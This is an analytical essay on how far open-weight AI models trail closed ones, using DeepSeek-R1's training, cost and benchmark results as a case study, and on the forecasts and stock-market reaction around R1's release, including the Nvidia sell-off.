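Two government bodies had tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6, but found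 its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025). By CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's lag was about two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall.

These three results are close enough to support an estimate of roughly half a year for the cyber lag in 2026. They don't show whether the lag was growing or shrinking, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and open models.

A lag measured in months can also hide a sudden advance. AISI reported that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. When they appeared, an open model that was already behind fell much further behind in ability, but its lag still grew by only one day per day.

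### Limits, in both directions

Epoch AI gave two reasons why its May 2026 figure might be too low. The first is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis, put the lag at four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Those figures are rough, because they rest on about 110 results in all, but a nearly twofold difference is large. It doesn't justify doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate, since the public and private benchmarks also differ in what they measure.

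The second reason is that a model needs enough public results to get a score. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for commercial or safety reasons, so the index excludes them. This hardly matters for a forecast about publicly available models.

Missing scores can also make the estimated lag too long. DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro four days after Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI's May table lists it without a score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that on another index, V4 Pro had the shortest lag of any record-setting open model, at 2.2 months. If V4 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6 on the ECI too, Epoch AI's average for May was too high.

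The choice of tests seems to matter as much as any of this. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which gives a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI compares the same model with GPT-5.2, which puts it about six months behind.

### What Epoch AI predicted

In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap was probably smaller than it looked, a prediction that its own later data can test. Several recent open models, "like gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2", had too few results to get a score, but Epoch AI thought they were likely to be better than the updated DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025, the best open model it could score.

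The prediction was partly right. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.79 and the updated R1 scores 142.19. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it doesn't support the claim that gpt-oss was better. Epoch AI was right about the gap, but because of a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking. That model was three months old in October and also had no score at the time, but it later got 145.81. Including it reduces the best open model's distance behind GPT-5 from more than ten points in the October table to about four.

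The November 2024 study's remark about a window for policymakers was correct in that closed models continued to reach new levels first. But the researchers didn't say in that sentence how long the window would last, and readers would naturally have taken the length from the headline.

### "About a year" as a forecast

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, eleven weeks after the November study. Someone who had read "about a year" as a forecast would have expected an open model to match o1-preview around September 2025, a year after o1-preview's release. R1 arrived almost eight months before that. It was also earlier than the low end of the range, since five months after o1-preview would have been 12 February 2025.

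Cottier's estimate described how long open models had taken so far, so this does not make it wrong. But nearly all the models behind it answered directly, and OpenAI's first reasoning models were then less than two months old. Nobody yet had data on how fast other companies could copy the technique, so a careful reader would have allowed for a much wider range of lags after o1-preview than before it.

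How would the same reader have done with later models? The scores in Epoch AI's and Epoch AI's tables make it possible to count the wait from a closed model's release until an open model had a higher score:

| Closed model | Released | Open model that passed it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
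| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7½ months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9½ months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8½ months |

Epoch AI's estimate of "about a year" was too long for every model after GPT-4, though by less than three months for o3. Its October 2025 estimate of "3 months on average" was too short for GPT-5. GPT-5 was already almost three months old when that estimate was published, so, taken as a forecast, it implied that an open model would match GPT-5 within weeks. Kimi K2.6 did so in April 2026. If ties count, Kimi K2.5 might have drawn level in late January, when it scored 1.8 points below GPT-5, but that was still nearly six months after GPT-5's release.

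These are all OpenAI releases, and most were large steps forward. Open models matched some other leading models sooner. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, for example, passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 after only four months. The best single forecast of the lag behind a major closed release would have been seven or eight months, longer than either of Epoch AI's later averages for open models.

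## DeepSeek-R1 and the people who forecast AI

DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and much sooner than Epoch AI's estimate of "about a year". R1 surprised many people, some because it came so soon, some because it was so cheap, and some because it came from China.

### Expectations and warnings

Because o1-preview was so new, most of the forecasts that R1 tested were older and more general. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that open models would have a much harder time competing because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their key methods. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, estimated that America led China by two or three years. He changed his mind before R1 came out, saying in December that China had caught up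 remarkably in the previous six months.

Neither man named a test or a date, so their forecasts can't be scored properly. R1 is still a clear counterexample to Aschenbrenner's reasoning. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret and hidden its raw reasoning from users, but DeepSeek reproduced the result in four months.

There had also been public warnings. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site and claimed it performed about as well as o1-preview on two mathematics tests. DeepSeek did not publish the weights, so R1-Lite-Preview does not count as an open model, but it showed that the company had a working version of the technique. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, with open weights, the same month.

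The clearest warning came in December 2024, in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The report said that V3, a model that answers directly, had been improved by distilling reasoning ability from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", and that V3 already beat o1-preview on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A careful reader therefore knew by New Year that an R1 model existed and reasoned well enough to improve V3. Because DeepSeek usually published its weights, forecasters should by then have expected that an open model would probably match o1-preview within months.

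### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 has the same mixture-of-experts design as V3. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had learned to continue text, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program marks the attempt, and whatever led to good marks becomes more likely. DeepSeek mainly used problems with answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single final answer and programming tasks that come with tests.

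Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), DeepSeek's own researchers, describe the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each question the model writes 16 answers. Each answer gets a reward r for a correct result and for keeping to the required format, and the program then compares it with the other 15:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one A = −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct answers and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones, with a limit on how much it can change in one step. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model has nothing to learn from. A weak base model would waste most of its attempts this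 way. This is one reason Ege Erdil, in Epoch AI's newsletter *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (31 January 2025), thought that most of the difficulty was having a base model as good as V3.

DeepSeek first applied this procedure without any human-written examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer and it rechecked its steps more often, but its writing was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected answers, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

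### R1 beside o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December 2024, which was stronger than o1-preview. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
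| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

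Each model wins five of the ten tests. (Erdil counted six to five for o1, because the paper reports Codeforces in two ways.) But o1 wins by larger margins, leading by 17 points on SimpleQA, eight on Aider and four on GPQA, while R1 never leads by more than 2.5. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek had trained it hardest, but was behind on knowledge and some practical coding. Erdil added that developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own model, so he thought o1 was probably still somewhat better overall.

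DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, since DeepSeek seemed to be selling close to cost.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The figure that people quoted most in January 2025 comes from the V3 report, published a month earlier. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and multiplied that by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1's own cost became public only later, in a revised version of the R1 paper. The two can be put together:

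| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

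DeepSeek stated that the V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the final run. It probably omits the cost of the reasoning model that helped train V3 too, since 5,000 chip-hours would hardly have been enough to train that model. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1's release, Dario Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of this generation, which he valued at around $1 billion. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and keeps its models closed, and he said he couldn't be certain the reports were true.

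Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated even the final run. Erdil checked this against the size of the model and its training data, which imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing that many operations on 2,048 chips in 55 days would take only about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed. He wrote that, if anything, the run looked expensive for a model of this design. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. They give a cost of only $2.9 million because they assume cheaper chip time. The reported number of chip-hours is therefore quite well supported, but the dollar figure depends on the assumed rental price.

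Erdil also estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million, and he thought the true figure was as likely to be higher as lower. DeepSeek later reported $294,000. Erdil had assumed 1,024 questions at each training step and 64 answers to each question, based on an earlier DeepSeek paper. DeepSeek actually used 32 questions and 16 answers to each. Over the whole run for R1-Zero, it generated about a hundredth as many answers as he had assumed, but each cost roughly twenty times as much, partly because the answers were longer, so the errors mostly cancelled out. His main conclusion, that the reasoning stage was cheap compared with the base model, was correct by a wide margin, since that stage took 5% of the chip-hours.

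### A lag of 34 days, 130 days or eight and a half months

If R1 matched the December version of o1, as DeepSeek's own table indicates, the lag was 34 days. Raschka puts it at 130 days. Cloutier and colleagues put it at eight and a half months because, in their tests, R1 had not caught up with o1 in January 2025, and only R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released on 28 May, matched it.

Raschka counts from the release of o1-preview, the first closed model with R1's score. Cloutier and colleagues count until an open model matches o1 on a set of tests they chose for the period, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. R1 was 12.1 points short of o1 on their composite score, and the May update closed the gap with a score of 78. Both counts start on 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview was released, so they differ only in whether R1 or its May update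 ends the count.

The longer figure may be too long, because Cloutier and colleagues name "o1" as the model to beat but count from the release of o1-preview. If they tested the full o1, which came out on 5 December, then DeepSeek took under six months to equal it. Epoch AI's index falls between the two accounts: R1 passed o1-preview on the day R1 was released, but no open model passed o1 until July 2025. Taken together, the evidence suggests that open models took about four months to match o1-preview and six to eight months to match o1, both less than a year.

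### The speed

The day after DeepSeek-R1's release, Lambert told readers of *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* to "ring the true o1 replication bells". He presumably wrote "true" because earlier claims to have replicated o1 had been wrong.

Sam Altman responded on X on 27 January, calling R1 impressive, particularly for its price, and saying OpenAI would obviously deliver much better models. Four days later, taking questions on Reddit, he said OpenAI would keep less of a lead than it had in previous years. He also said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, but that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing its approach was not its highest priority.

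Altman's remarks turned out about right. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's next big release, o3, kept its lead for nine and a half months, compared with 16 for GPT-4. In August 2025 the company also published the weights of two smaller models. But Altman spoke of a smaller lead only after R1 had shown it, so his remark was more a candid admission than a prediction.

Amodei said he was less surprised. He wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention in December, as it had at Anthropic. He thought R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, and that this happened quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Companies had spent so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", when anyone with a strong base model could, for the moment, produce a good reasoning model.

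DeepSeek's later cost figures strongly support him. Any serious AI company could afford $294,000, and so could most universities. But Amodei gave R1-Zero little weight, and a commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objected. The commenter quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and asked whether the big laboratories had already known what it showed. This matters for forecasting because few companies could follow if training such a model required expensive human-written reasoning. R1-Zero showed that a base model, a program to mark its answers and enough attempts were sufficient, and DeepSeek published the method. Erdil added that fine-tuning a base model on a limited number of another model's reasoning traces is enough to make it reason competently. He thought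 this might explain why OpenAI hid o1's traces.

DeepSeek denied that R1's success had depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Its researchers found many answers written by OpenAI models among the web pages that V3 had learned from, and they acknowledge that V3 may have picked up some knowledge that way. They say they did not add such answers on purpose. Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

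R1 also looked better in its first weeks than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz gives several reasons in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. Users could read R1's whole chain of thought, unlike o1's, and found it fascinating. DeepSeek also released R1 just before a series of American models, and within two weeks, he writes, it was clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. People therefore formed their opinion of DeepSeek when its lag was at a low point. The May update got much less attention, although in tests by Cloutier and colleagues it was the version that really caught up with o1.

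### The cost, and whether it was on trend

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* described the small team and small budget as perhaps the most interesting thing about R1. Others did not believe the budget figure. Investors who sold Nvidia shares that month clearly had not expected the budget to be so small.

Amodei argued that nobody should have been astonished. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came most of a year after the American models it resembled, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so a model as good as those should have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than they were, by an amount worth another factor of two in training cost. In general terms

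expected saving = 4ᵗ × q

where t is the time in years and q is the allowance for lower quality. With t close to 1 and q = 2 this gives the factor of eight that he called totally normal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", he revealed. If that means $30 million, V3's final run was 5.4 times cheaper, which is slightly less than the trend predicted.

How well does this hold up? The result depends on two numbers that Amodei supplied himself. The fourfold rate was his guess, and the only published figure he gave for it was the 1.68-fold yearly improvement that his team had estimated in 2020, which covers better algorithms but not better hardware. The allowance for quality is debatable too. In DeepSeek's tests, the October 2024 version of Sonnet beat V3 by almost nine points at repairing real software and by six at graduate-level science, but V3 beat Sonnet by 23 points on AIME. Epoch AI's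 index puts V3 above the original Sonnet. Keeping the $30 million and a gap of 0.8 years, the different assumptions give:

| Yearly fall in cost | Quality allowance | Expected saving | V3's saving of 5.4, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2 | 6.1 | slightly behind |
| 4-fold | 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 times better |
| 1.68-fold | 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 times better |
| 1.68-fold | 1 | 1.5 | 3.6 times better |

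V3 was therefore somewhere between ordinary and very good, depending on the row, but not miraculous. The last row is the least plausible, because the 1.68 figure leaves out hardware and Amodei was surely right that progress had sped up since 2020.

Outsiders, however, didn't know what Sonnet had cost to train, but they could compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta had published the chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes this comparison. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Llama took 30.84 million on better chips and was no better than V3, perhaps worse. That is an elevenfold saving in five months, when a fourfold yearly trend predicts a factor of 1.8. Meta had chosen a plain design for stability, which took much more compute, so Llama's figure overstated how much such a model needed. People who knew only the published record were right to be surprised in December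 2024, though people at Anthropic had less reason to be.

Erdil reached much the same conclusion as Amodei without inside figures or Amodei's commercial interest. He pointed out that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients in public during 2024. For example, V3 saved memory with multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with V2 in the middle of the year. He thought better algorithms explained why V3 did significantly better than Llama 3 70B with about half the compute. He guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the American laboratories in efficiency, while Amodei compared V3 to American models seven to ten months older.

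Both wrote after R1's release, when it was easy to find a trend that led to the known result. Erdil had at least published an analysis of V3's design a few days before the release. Neither essay cites an earlier forecast that an open model would reach o1's level by January 2025 at this price.

The cost is also relevant to Altman's 2023 remark that a team with $10 million could not hope to compete in training foundation models. The final runs for V3 and R1 together cost about $6 million, but DeepSeek could plan them only after years of research and many trial runs on chips it already had. Nobody has shown that a team could develop R1 from scratch for $10 million.

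### The country

Schmidt's estimate of two or three years was the clearest error here, and he had corrected it himself. The only thing Amodei found unusual about V3 was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in cost. He wrote that this had never happened before and was geopolitically significant.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the American ban on advanced chips was. His statement fits Amodei's description of DeepSeek as a well-funded laboratory better than the popular view of it as a low-budget project.

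Many people took R1 as proof that US export controls had failed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes only that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. Amodei replied that the controls had never been meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 chip to China until October 2023, when the United States tightened the rules. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before then, V3 shows what a Chinese company could do under the looser rules, but we can learn very little from it about the stricter ones.

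A forecaster who assumed that the export controls would quickly hold China back was still wrong. DeepSeek had enough chips to train V3 a year after the controls tightened.

### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei used the essay to make predictions of his own. On 3 December 2026, almost two years later, they stood as follows:

| Forecast of January 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It will "rapidly cease to be true" that several companies can make good reasoning models | wrong |
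| American companies will soon achieve the same savings as DeepSeek | not testable |
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026–2027 | open until the end of 2027 |
| Several American companies will have millions of chips in 2026–2027 | open until the end of 2027 |
| If China cannot get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a time | open, and conditional |

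The first matters most for open models. The number of companies making good reasoning models grew instead of falling. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta all published the weights of some, and Amazon did the same on 1 December 2026 with Ergo, which Raschka puts 175 days behind the closed frontier at release. Amodei did have a point about rising costs. Open models took about twice as long to pass o1, o3 and GPT-5 as they had taken to pass o1-preview, as one would expect if the cheap early gains were running out. Many companies were making good models even though open models still trailed the best. In September 2026 Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

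The second can't be checked because closed laboratories don't publish the cost of their training runs. They may well have made the savings and spent them on larger models, as Amodei expected.

The forecasts about chips are harder to judge because they are tied to a level of AI that may not arrive by 2027. Amodei thought such systems would need millions of chips and that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting those chips. China's best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in November 2026. That counts somewhat against his expectation that the controls would make a large difference by then, unless the next generation of models needs far more chips than this one did. The evidence is inconclusive because he was predicting who would have the most powerful systems, not who would stay two or three months behind.

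## DeepSeek-R1 and the stock market

Investors reacted to the R1 paper a week after it came out. On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for training and running AI models, lost $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street up to then. Share prices depend on expected profits, so the fall amounted to a forecast that demand for chips would be weaker than investors had thought.

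### A week of delay

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes the V3 report, including the $5.6 million cost figure |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on a day when the US stock market is closed |
| 22 January | AI shares rally after President Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for AI infrastructure |
| 24 January | The blogger Jeffrey Emanuel publishes a long argument for betting against Nvidia |
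| 26 January | DeepSeek's app passes ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store |
| 27 January | Nvidia falls 17% |
| 28 January | Google searches for DeepSeek peak in the United States, and Nvidia regains about 8% |

Most of the closing figures for that Monday come from a Reuters report, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee). The figures for Amazon and Meta come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, and Apple's comes from Morningstar's *AI stock rout*.

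| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | data centres, a Stargate backer | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | models and data centres | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | data centres, an investor in OpenAI | −2.1% |
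| Amazon | data centres | +0.2% |
| Meta | models and data centres | +1.9% |
| Apple | phones and computers | +3.3% |

Shares in companies that sell chips, power and equipment fell most, while shares in some of their biggest customers rose. Investors seem to have worried less about who would have the best model than about how much hardware anyone would need. Electricity companies had boomed for a year on expected demand from data centres, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Upended the White-Hot US Power Market* (2025).

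The sell-off came on the 27th, although the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. The market was closed on the 20th, which explains one day of the delay. AI shares rose on Wednesday the 22nd, so either few investors had taken in the news about R1 or Stargate mattered more to them.

Taboga argues that prices moved once data on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. The timing of searches for DeepSeek fits this explanation. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that they jumped on the release date, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. But investors learn nothing new about the cost of training from an app's popularity, and serving millions of extra users requires more chips.

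A second explanation is that Emanuel's blog post triggered the sell-off. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, says he saw only 35 people reading the 12,000-word post the day after he published it. Then two well-known investors shared it with their millions of followers on X. Unlike the app chart, the post made an argument about Nvidia. But the evidence for its influence is mostly timing, and it spread the same weekend the app topped the chart, so timing can't separate their effects.

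Deutsche Bank pointed instead to the state of the market. The big technology companies were about to report their earnings, and the previous week's news of enormous AI investments had made investors nervous about whether the spending was necessary. This helps explain why the reaction was so large, but not why it came on that Monday. Most likely, old information reached many investors at once when they were already uneasy.

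### What event studies measure

Some of Nvidia's fall would have happened anyway, since the whole market was down that day. An event study tries to remove this part. The researcher first looks at a quiet period before the event and estimates how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return this relationship predicts:

AR = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return and Rₘ is the market's. β (beta) is how many percent the share usually moves when the market moves one percent, and α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

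Nvidia fell by $24.20 to $118.42, so it had closed at $142.62 on the Friday, and its return was −24.20 / 142.62 = −17.0%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Suppose that α is zero and that Nvidia's β is 2, a round assumption for a volatile technology share. Then

AR = −17.0% − (2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%

or about $490 billion of the $593 billion. With a β of 1 the abnormal return would be −15.5%, and with a β of 3 it would be −12.5%. The market's own fall therefore explains little of Nvidia's. The calculation even removes too much, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the index and pulled it down.

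Zhao applied a fuller version of this method to US companies from 21 to 28 January, also adjusting for company size and for share price relative to the company's assets. Developers of generative AI and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This loss was much smaller than Nvidia's on Monday, partly because the window includes the Stargate rally and Tuesday's rebound. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares.

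Zhao was more interested in the companies that use AI. She counted how often managers mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, and compared companies above and below the median. Shares of the companies that mentioned it more did 1.2% better after R1's release, and the gain was larger for those short of money, which should benefit most from a free model. For the 733 companies in this group, the gain came to about $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. President Trump took office on the day R1 came out, so Zhao repeated the test with words about tariffs and found no effect. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it suggests that investors expected R1 both to reduce profits and to move them from the sellers of AI to its users.

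Zhao asked Chinese listed companies on public investor forums whether they used DeepSeek, and 23.2% of the 925 that replied said they had deployed it. Cloutier and colleagues' claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work therefore looks exaggerated, though companies answering their own investors had a reason to sound up to date.

Among Chinese AI shares, hardware suppliers did best. *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* (Li, 2025) studied 152 AI companies listed in mainland China and found an average cumulative abnormal return of 5.9% from the release to ten trading days later. The average was 15.1% for companies selling computing power and 4.9% for those selling applications. Investors in China apparently expected DeepSeek's success to bring business to local suppliers, while investors in New York were selling Nvidia.

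Li's overall figure is much less certain than it looks. Its t-statistic is 15.2, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. But the sample size is 1,672, or 152 companies times 11 days, so the test counts each company 11 times. Counting each company once divides the t-statistic by √11, which gives 4.6. When Li used a broader market index, the average return fell from 5.9% to 1.1%, with a corrected t-statistic of 0.9. Over 20 days, the same change of index moves the return from +3.6% to −4.2%. These results don't support Li's conclusion that the choice of index makes no difference.

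R1 was an unusual release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that in the days around 29 frontier model releases, the shares most exposed to AI generally did better than others. It lists R1 twice, once for its release and once for the market's reaction a week later. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) compared market movements around 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term US government bond yields typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the open releases and fell by about as much around the closed ones. He also found some sign that shares of American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, but those results were too noisy to support a conclusion. Neither study shows that investors normally sell chip shares when a good open model comes out.

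### The forecast in the price, and the Jevons argument

Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management, gave the pessimistic forecast that day. He told Reuters that DeepSeek's claims, if true, could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for large data centres and new power stations. By this reasoning, if the same model takes a tenth of the computing power, the industry needs a tenth of the chips.

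That assumes people will want the same amount of AI at the lower price. The opposing argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use steam for more purposes. Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which says how strongly use responds to price. If use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price of a unit of AI work, then

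total spending = price × use, which is proportional to p^(1 − ε)

If the price falls to a tenth, the result is:

| Elasticity ε | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

The two sides therefore disagree about whether ε is above or below 1. *State of AI* found a weak link between price and use across models on OpenRouter, which implies an elasticity below 0.1. An elasticity that low for total demand would be very bad for Nvidia, but a comparison between models is almost no evidence of how much more AI people would use if all of it became cheaper.

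Several people who called the sell-off an overreaction gave reasons other than the Jevons paradox. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities argued that launching a competitive model was far easier than building the infrastructure that only Nvidia supplied. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, describes Ives as one of Wall Street's best-known technology optimists. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, said DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs rather than data centres. Morgan's argument was poor because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware even when people use it from a phone or PC.

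### Nvidia's sales and the spending of its customers

Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. In the quarter to July 2026 it was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, including $89 billion from data centres, Fortune reported in August. Nvidia's largest customers, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. Not all of that spending is for AI chips, but these figures show no sign of falling demand.

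Nvidia's later share price is a better test of whether the investors who sold were right than its growth alone, because it shows whether expectations ended up lower than before the sell-off. The stock traded at 56 times earnings in January 2025, when investors were already counting on years of fast growth, and those who sold may only have expected that growth to be slower. Sherwood News reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, made up its losses within days and that Nvidia was up 60% a year later. If that gain is measured from Monday's close, the share price was about $189, a third higher than on the Friday before the fall.

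The forecast that cheaper models would mean less spending on chips was therefore wrong about both sales and the share price. But the fall in the share price may not have reflected much confidence in that forecast. Suppose investors saw some chance that cheap models would halve Nvidia's future profits, and otherwise expected no change. An abnormal fall of 14% then corresponds to a probability of 0.14 / 0.5 = 28%. If the bad case did not happen, the Brier score is (0.28 − 0)² = 0.078, which is respectable. The sellers would have been badly wrong only if they thought the bad case likely, and we can't tell from the share price whether they did.

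Jevons's side got the direction right. Taboga calls the growth in Nvidia's revenue the Jevons paradox in practice, and supports this with usage on OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 |

On OpenRouter, use of the four companies' closed models grew 39-fold in eighteen months, while use of all other models, including the cheap open ones, grew about 236-fold. If low prices create demand, we would expect the cheaper group to grow faster, but part of its faster growth must come from customers switching. OpenRouter also handles only a small share of the world's AI use.

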